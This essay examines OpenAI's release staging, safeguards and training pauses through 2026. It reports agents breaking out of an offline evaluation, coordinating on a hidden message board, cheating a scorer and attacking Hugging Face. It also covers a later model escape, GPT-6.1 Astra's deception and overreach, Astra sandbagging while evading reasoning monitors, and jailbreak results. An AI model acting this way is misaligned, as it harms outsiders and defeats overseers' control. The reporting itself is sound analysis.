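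The early limits had several purposes. OpenAI showed users a summary of o1-preview's reasoning but hid the full text, partly so that it could monitor the text and partly to protect its lead over competitors. Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, was open only to people paying $200 a month. The price kept the first group small, but people who can pay it are not necessarily more careful. OpenAI kept deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, out of the API while studying whether people could use it for mass persuasion.

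ChatGPT agent combined the abilities of Operator and deep research. It was the first system OpenAI treated as High in biology, meaning it might help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this but applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Scores on one hacking test had already risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within months. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though every new model would reach High.

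OpenAI has staged its releases by three measures. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in increasing sizes. From 2020 to 2022 it let growing numbers of people use GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, and in 2023 it rolled GPT-4 out to subscribers and a waitlist of developers. By 2026 it was limiting access mainly by function and by the user's identity, so a security researcher could get a model to write a working attack, while a student using the same model could not.

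This approach suits a model that is useful for many things and dangerous for a few. But the dangerous ability is in the Astra model that everyone uses, so the staging works only as long as the filters and identity checks do. GPT-2's staged release did not have this weakness. In the spring of 2019, the public did not have the large model, so nobody could get its abilities by tricking the small one.

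### How trusted access works

An ordinary user's request to Astra passes through several layers of protection:

1. Astra itself may refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to turn down dangerous requests.
2. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them watch patterns inside the model and can pause an answer while another system checks it.
3. A slower model, trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules, decides what kind of danger the answer presents and blocks it if the risk is too high.
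4. If an account keeps triggering these systems, OpenAI may restrict it, ban it or invite the user to apply for trusted access.

Trusted access loosens some of these restrictions for people whose work requires it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes an earlier version with three levels. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised attacks on a client's own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives most defenders OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for their work, and Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

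Astra will carry out far more security requests with Blue than without it. According to OpenAI, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Blue. On simulated attacks for authorised testing, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra with Blue also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. It fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, many of them outside Blue's intended scope.

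Individuals have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security to use Blue. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have permission to test, and tells them not to connect it to products for their own customers. Approved partners, however, can build the models into security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This means OpenAI has not vetted everyone who benefits. A separate programme for biology admits only vetted organisations.

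Trusted access gives vetted defenders a head start over attackers, but OpenAI admitted that its limits on Astra would also stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported. Some researchers say that even Blue is too restrictive and puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint is stronger for attacks that an open model can carry out than for attacks that require the best closed models, because the limits on those models also keep attackers out.

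Vetting is also better at establishing who people are than at predicting what they will do. OpenAI lists the hijacking of trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. It also worries about users who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across several sessions or accounts.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company reached this conclusion the night before, and promised tighter security, monitoring of every agent built on Astra and tests by government agencies. After pausing some of the work, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to follow "in the coming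 days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The rating rested mainly on the browser attack and a similar test in which Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Benchmarks provided weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a test from more recent flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws.

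Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, confirmed that Astra was a large advance. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical depends on success against hardened systems, and the evidence for that comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests. If the rating is too high, the error is a reassuring one, because a higher rating obliges OpenAI to do more.

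To justify the release, OpenAI also had to show that attackers could not easily use these skills and that Astra would not misuse them on its own. The table compares OpenAI's main results with those from outside groups. Where two figures appear, Astra's comes first and GPT-5.6 Sol's second.

| Question | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model attack systems outside its task? | 0% and 55.4% of runs with planted targets | UK AI Security Institute: 60 of 499 Astra runs with ambiguous instructions |
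| Does it try to get round a blocked command? | 0% and 5% of runs | None reported |
| Does it work around other warnings? | 19% and 64% of runs | None reported |
| Does it cause harm in office tasks, without the confirmation policy? | 3.4% and 18.8% of runs | None reported |
| Does it refuse known types of cyber jailbreak? | 91.5% and 59% refused | Four firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria |
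| Does it handle the most dangerous biology requests safely? | 99.8% and 94.3% handled safely | SecureBio: 82.9% and 66.2% refused |
| Do hidden instructions hijack it? | Resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% | Gray Swan: attackers succeed in 8.5% and 27.0% of scenarios within 15 attempts |

Outsiders agreed that Astra was harder to misuse than Sol, but their results were often less favorable than OpenAI's, partly because they asked harder or different questions. However, most of these findings appear in OpenAI's own system card.

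The results in the first row disagree most sharply. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face attack and found that Astra never went for the planted targets, even when its real task was nearly impossible. In the institute's simulation, Astra wrote malicious code for outside software projects and created false identities to win developers' trust. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The zero in OpenAI's test is therefore a real improvement on Sol in one kind of situation, but it is poor evidence about other kinds, as OpenAI acknowledges.

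OpenAI's attackers had developed the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so the results made Sol look worse than it would in normal use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's gain probably came from more than memorising defences. The four firms counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them before launch.

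OpenAI partly depends on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and this safeguard became less reliable with Astra, which was much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote. The UK institute found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing down any reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers on one set of questions, but caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

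OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered the model less likely to misbehave, and because monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack in the planted-target test. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical post on LessWrong, accepts most of OpenAI's main claims but argues that some of the better behaviour might be a warning sign. This concern is reasonable, because a low rate of visible misbehaviour is less reassuring if the model is better at hiding its intentions, and OpenAI's tests cannot fully distinguish better behaviour from better concealment.

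When Astra works for customers, OpenAI also monitors it for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before the monitor steps in. For some API requests, the monitor cannot link separate steps into one task. This limitation is a concern because failures in the long-running model OpenAI had tested could build up over many steps.

On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had increased both the number of people using it and the time it could spend acting for them.

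### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to the entire GPT-6 Cyber model based on customers' identity. CNA reported that selected Daybreak Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only High. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI required further identity and security checks, monitored the model for rule-breaking and had it check in more often during risky work. It said the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra did not refuse them.

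Twelve days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to paying customers. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI called them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. Access with fewer cybersecurity refusals was to be limited at launch to a smaller group that OpenAI had separately approved within Daybreak Red. Other customers therefore had models with underlying skill at least comparable to that of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had reserved for vetted users, and only the safeguards kept them from using it.

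Price offers little protection either. GPT-6.2 Sol is also rated Critical, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released eight weeks earlier, was rated only High in cybersecurity.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally released model to be rated High for AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The tests supporting the rating included finding out why experiments failed and shortening the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz called the gain on the training test a huge jump.

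The main danger here comes from research agents rather than ordinary customers. OpenAI worries that an agent could alter test results, add hidden flaws to research software or mislead staff about an experiment, and that the damage would carry over to later models. Limiting what subscribers can ask does not prevent this, so OpenAI expanded its monitoring and further isolated its own training and testing. Mowshowitz thought these steps were worth something but doubted they would be enough "if it mattered most".

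### Higher ratings and broad release

OpenAI's ratings rose from Medium to High and then to Critical in two years, yet it kept releasing the models to paying customers. Critics can reasonably ask whether any rating would prevent a general release if even the highest leads to one within days.

OpenAI answers that the ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards, and that it decides whether to release a model based on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Its older framework similarly applied the limit of Medium to a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High. For GPT-5.6, it added the classifiers that monitor the model's internal patterns. It then trained Astra to refuse more reliably and set stricter limits on suspicious accounts. The Hugging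 Face attack happened during an evaluation with the normal safeguards switched off, and OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that they would have prevented it.

The record supports much of this reply. OpenAI withheld more functions from ordinary users of Astra than from those of o1-preview, and outside testers found Astra harder to misuse than Sol. But monitoring a model's reasoning became less reliable with Astra and again with GPT-6.2 Astra. In Mowshowitz's judgement, OpenAI only partly made up for the GPT-6.2 models' weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

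The ratings are also becoming less informative. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might need a fifth level above Critical, because any model better at hacking than Astra will get the same label. Evaluators disagree about how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved. The UK institute placed it at the frontier of hacking ability, while Irregular measured no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

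## When has OpenAI held a model back?

OpenAI warned that it might rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, its highest rating, but released the model less than a month later. Even the prospect of that rating has so far only delayed a launch. OpenAI has held models back longer over other concerns. The table lists the main cases since ChatGPT.

| Case | Trigger | Length | Known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
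| Voice Engine, 2024 | Fear of impersonation in an election year | At least a year | Unknown | Still closed to the public in March 2025 |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | More safety tests before an irreversible step | 25 days from the second delay | A missed launch date | Release on 5 August 2025 |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Contributed to Astra's delay of some weeks | Stronger safeguards |
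| Largest training run, 2026 | The same | Until 28 August | Unknown | New safety and security requirements |
| Training pause, September 2026 | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | "Real competitive cost", without a figure | Repairs after further tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work | Never released | A missed October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place 50 days later |

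### Two delays before 2026

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a tool that could produce speech in a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It could help patients who had lost their voices, but it could also help fraudsters. OpenAI let a small group of partners try it and said it would decide on a wider release after a public discussion. It also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity. The announcement alerted people to voice cloning before OpenAI's tool was widely available for misuse. This offered limited protection, though, because ElevenLabs and other companies already sold voice cloning. OpenAI withheld only the cloning function and kept using the underlying model for ChatGPT's preset voices.

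In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It postponed the release in June and again on 11 July, the second time to run more safety tests and without setting a new date, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced a competing model, Kimi K2, the same week. Before publishing, OpenAI retrained its model as an attacker might and concluded that the retrained model was still below the High threshold. It released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

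In both cases, as with GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI acted on harms it expected, but in 2026 it responded to things its models had already done.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using versions with fewer safeguards than those it gives customers. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

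METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. They sent about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

No person had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. By the time of the attack, the agents had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers looked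 legitimate, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the attack. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. When a related security problem arose on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, Forlini reported, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

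OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The outside investigation gives some support to OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying events between 26 June and 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the week when OpenAI discovered its role, so the explanation for the late discovery comes mostly from the company itself.

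### What the attack means for iterative deployment

OpenAI's doctrine mostly concerns what happens after a release. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Withholding the model from customers did not prevent the attack, and waitlists, identity checks and account bans could not have helped either, because they control what customers do.

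The harm also came from a procedure meant to make releases safer. OpenAI runs these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it weakens some safeguards to see what the model can do. More thorough testing can therefore put outsiders in more danger unless the developer also improves its containment.

Still, the attack partly fits the argument for small steps. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and it did no damage too large to repair easily. If developers are going to make mistakes like this, it is better to make them before models become much stronger. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning shot but added that it might be the last one. If so, OpenAI would have less room to learn from its next mistake than the argument for small steps assumes.

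Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that when Hugging Face sought AI help with its defence, Anthropic's models refused and it had to use an open Chinese model. This supports giving defenders wide access to capable models. The incident also shows that a laboratory's secret tests can expose outsiders to abilities they have had no chance to prepare for.

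On 20 July, the day it identified its agents as the attackers, OpenAI published its post, which presented the lessons from its internal long-running model as support for iterative deployment. The attack had already shown that learning this way can do serious harm even when the model isn't released.

### Two weeks in summer, and a longer wait

Immediately after discovering its role, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

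The attack and evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity led to the summer's restrictions. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's release, a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

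It is unclear how much of the pause was due to the framework. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Both statements could be true, since the attack may have forced the first stoppages while Astra's rating raised the standard for resuming work. But OpenAI announced its concern about Astra only on 7 August, more than two weeks after it discovered its role in the attack. The pause seems to have started because of an accident, and the company's rules then influenced how it continued.

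OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Astra came out some weeks late, which mattered commercially because OpenAI considers cybersecurity an important source of revenue. OpenAI did not say how much the standards cost in total, so outsiders cannot compare that amount with its other spending.

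OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning for longer. It used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards, and restarted the large one on 28 August once its new requirements were in place. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the version released on 3 September did not depend on it. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in early September.

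These measures slowed OpenAI considerably but did not stop it. According to Forkast, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had just disclosed other cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security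 concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

OpenAI had AI agents test its defences and then repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the pause within a few days of starting it but did not disclose its end until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not judge whether the condition for restarting was demanding.

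OpenAI said it had contained the September incident, and it seems to have reacted faster than in July. But a model had still got past the kind of barrier that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening.

METR and Redwood Research raised further doubts on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

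### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR reported that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the problem in July, when the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

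*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. These faults are worse in combination, because a user who is misled about an agent's work may not discover what it did without permission.

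This is the best evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model. The company gave up the launch of a flagship that was almost ready to sell because of the results of its own tests. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thought a publicity stunt was unlikely because investors had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, though he expected people to suspect one.

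OpenAI still planned to keep the same underlying model and correct the faults in later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling the earlier version of Astra and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, 2026).

Jain's public explanation included no measurable standard that outsiders could use to judge the replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, so its release does not show that it was safer overall.

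GPT-6 Astra also stayed available. Withdrawing a product that customers depend on is harder than stopping a launch. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had attacked outside targets in simulations. Jackson cited the result as a reminder that models already on sale carry risks too.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September proposal would make developers of the most capable models justify continuing a run of reinforcement learning, ideally with a safety case. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's proposal would require a justification earlier, during training, when the developer may not yet have a product. *Safety cases for frontier AI*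 (2024) had already suggested that developers should be able to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop, which includes training them.

The July attack illustrates what such a document would have to establish. A developer might claim that the agents in a training run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. It could support this with three arguments:

1. The agents cannot reach outside systems.
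2. If they do, monitoring will alert staff before they cause serious harm.
3. Staff can then stop the run in time.

The developer would need evidence for each, such as results from tests in which other agents tried to escape. In July the first two failed, and the third was useless because nobody knew there was anything to stop. In September the first failed again, but OpenAI says it contained the incident. METR and Redwood found a weakness in monitoring, so a developer should not rely too heavily on the second argument either.

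A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, at least during training. During the summer, training continued until OpenAI found a problem and stopped it. If OpenAI's proposal became a requirement, a run would wait until the developer had shown that it was safe to continue. Brundage had worried in 2025 that the burden would fall on others, with OpenAI continuing to release models unless someone proved that danger was imminent.

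How much a safety case achieves depends on who can reject it. Since the 1990s, British law has required operators of offshore oil platforms to have a regulator accept their safety case before they start work. By November 2026, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training before a model could move towards release. But its leaders still approve or reject the safeguards.

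### Did OpenAI keep its promise, and should the choice be its own?

In 2023 OpenAI promised to be more cautious as it approached AGI, and to significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. If he is right, the promise of greater caution should already apply.

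A favourable reading of 2026 is that the feedback loop worked. OpenAI learned from the July attack that persistent agents could exceed their instructions in dangerous ways. It demanded better evidence of alignment, stopped again when another model got out, and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for a related fault. Its rivals kept working in the meantime, and OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

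Much of this is persuasive, but OpenAI learned most of these lessons from accidents and tests inside the company. The lessons support learning from experience and stopping when the results are bad, though they are not evidence that OpenAI needed to release the models to the public.

OpenAI also changed how it trains models more than how often it releases them. Between 3 September and 17 November it released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Cyber and the two GPT-6.2 models. It kept the part of its promise about caution but has not yet significantly changed its policy of continuous deployment.

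The 2023 promise had no threshold, but OpenAI has started to propose some. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the first should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Such thresholds would be easier to check than the 2023 promise. OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point for standards that all the leading laboratories would share, so it may have little effect until they agree.

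Jackson thinks OpenAI was right about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. He points to the company's repeated failures to contain its models and says it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He would object even if the company had a clean record, because each developer gains financially from having the best model. A trailing company may be tempted to release a risky one while a more careful rival waits. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

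The events of 2026 strongly support his argument. OpenAI decided when to pause, which repairs were sufficient and when to tell the public that training had resumed. A regulator would still need much help from the company, since OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests. The regulator would also need authority over unreleased models, because a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra but not the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

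## Did OpenAI's releases speed up its competitors?

Critics argue that OpenAI's releases, above all ChatGPT, led other companies to build and sell AI sooner than they would have otherwise. They also argue that OpenAI made racing normal, so that companies came to accept hurried launches and weaker precautions as necessary to keep up. Either claim could be true without the other, since a rival might release a product months earlier than planned and still test it properly.

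Both charges matter on OpenAI's own terms. It wants small steps so that people have time between them, and a race shortens that time.

### The winter after ChatGPT

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported in December 2022. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work, returned for meetings about chatbots. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

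Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and closest partner, launched a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology the day after Google's announcement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was openly trying to provoke Google. He told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

Microsoft released Bing's chatbot to the public while it was competing with Google. The chatbot soon threatened some users, and Microsoft cut conversations to five exchanges. Alexander suggested that Microsoft had received a rough version of GPT-4 and skipped training steps that OpenAI would have carried out, though he called this total guesswork.

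Investment followed quickly. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes "a frenzy of hype and investment" that reshaped the whole technology industry. Stanford University's AI Index reports that private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, although private investment in AI as a whole fell. Nvidia's data centre revenue roughly tripled in its next financial year, from $15 billion to $47.5 billion.

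Bard is good evidence that ChatGPT led Google to release a chatbot sooner. The investment probably mattered more in the long run, because it paid for the chips that companies used to train later models.

### Claude, finished and unreleased

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. TIME reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it and continued internal safety tests, partly because he wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

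Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared the two decisions in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Their subject was costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Talk is cheap, so a company that wants others to believe it cares about safety has to give something up. They sorted such signals into four kinds:

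- A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for example by building testing facilities.
- It accepts instalment costs when it commits itself to paying later, for example through continuing inspections.
- It takes on reducible costs when it pays at the outset but may recover the money, for example by investing in AI whose workings people can understand.

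The three authors classed Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, because the company gave up income and attention it could not recover later. They contrasted the delay with OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which researchers had received well. The report was much less effective as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the ChatGPT launch four months earlier overshadowed it.

They acknowledged that OpenAI had not meant ChatGPT to attract much attention, but argued that its success pressured other companies, which tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" for faster approval. By waiting, they wrote, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid this kind of frantic corner-cutting. According to the New York Times, Altman objected to the paper and told colleagues that it was harmful to OpenAI while American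 regulators were investigating the company.

The green lane is the most direct evidence for the charge about norms because it was a change in a rival's procedures. It doesn't show how much safety Google lost, if any, since a faster review may drop useful checks or only reduce waiting time.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude also shows how little one company can achieve by holding back. Competitors had little way of knowing about the delay in 2022, and the race began anyway. TIME judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

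### What OpenAI's forecasters said about GPT-4

OpenAI had considered the problem before it released GPT-4. In the model's system card, it used the term "acceleration risk" for three dangers: a race between developers that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of powerful AI. OpenAI said this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch.

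OpenAI recruited forecasters chosen for their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict how changes to the launch date, the publicity and the way it would sell the model would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

OpenAI also cautioned that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It didn't name ChatGPT, but ChatGPT fits that description.

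OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries, and expected the main effect to be greater demand abroad for competing products. Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced its plans for Ernie Bot in February, after ChatGPT's release, and presented the bot two days after GPT-4 came out. Because Baidu's plans came before GPT-4, the timing doesn't confirm the forecast.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, which would have moved the launch to mid-September 2023. The launch was not especially quiet either. OpenAI held a live demonstration and presented companies that were already using the model, and Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on GPT-4 since February. OpenAI did withhold the model's size and training methods for competitive and safety reasons, which made GPT-4 harder to copy.

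OpenAI sensibly asked forecasters about acceleration, published their uncomfortable answer, and then mostly did the opposite of what it favored. That counts seriously against the company, though it may have had good reasons. The system card does not report how much acceleration the forecasters expected the delay to prevent. Waiting six months to prevent a week of acceleration would have been a large sacrifice, but the case for waiting would have been strong if it prevented half a year. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental. Without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the company weighed the forecast and rejected it or simply set it aside.

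### When a rival goes first

In its founding charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander thought this was a great start but asked who would judge the odds, what would count as AGI and which projects would qualify as safety-conscious.

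The other promise applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower its requirements in that case, but the company must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a rival is already selling a model that will help anyone design a dangerous virus, OpenAI's strict filters inconvenience honest biologists but stop few criminals, who can use the rival's model instead. Relaxing the filters slightly might then do little harm. It might even make the world safer, if customers moved from the careless company to the more careful one.

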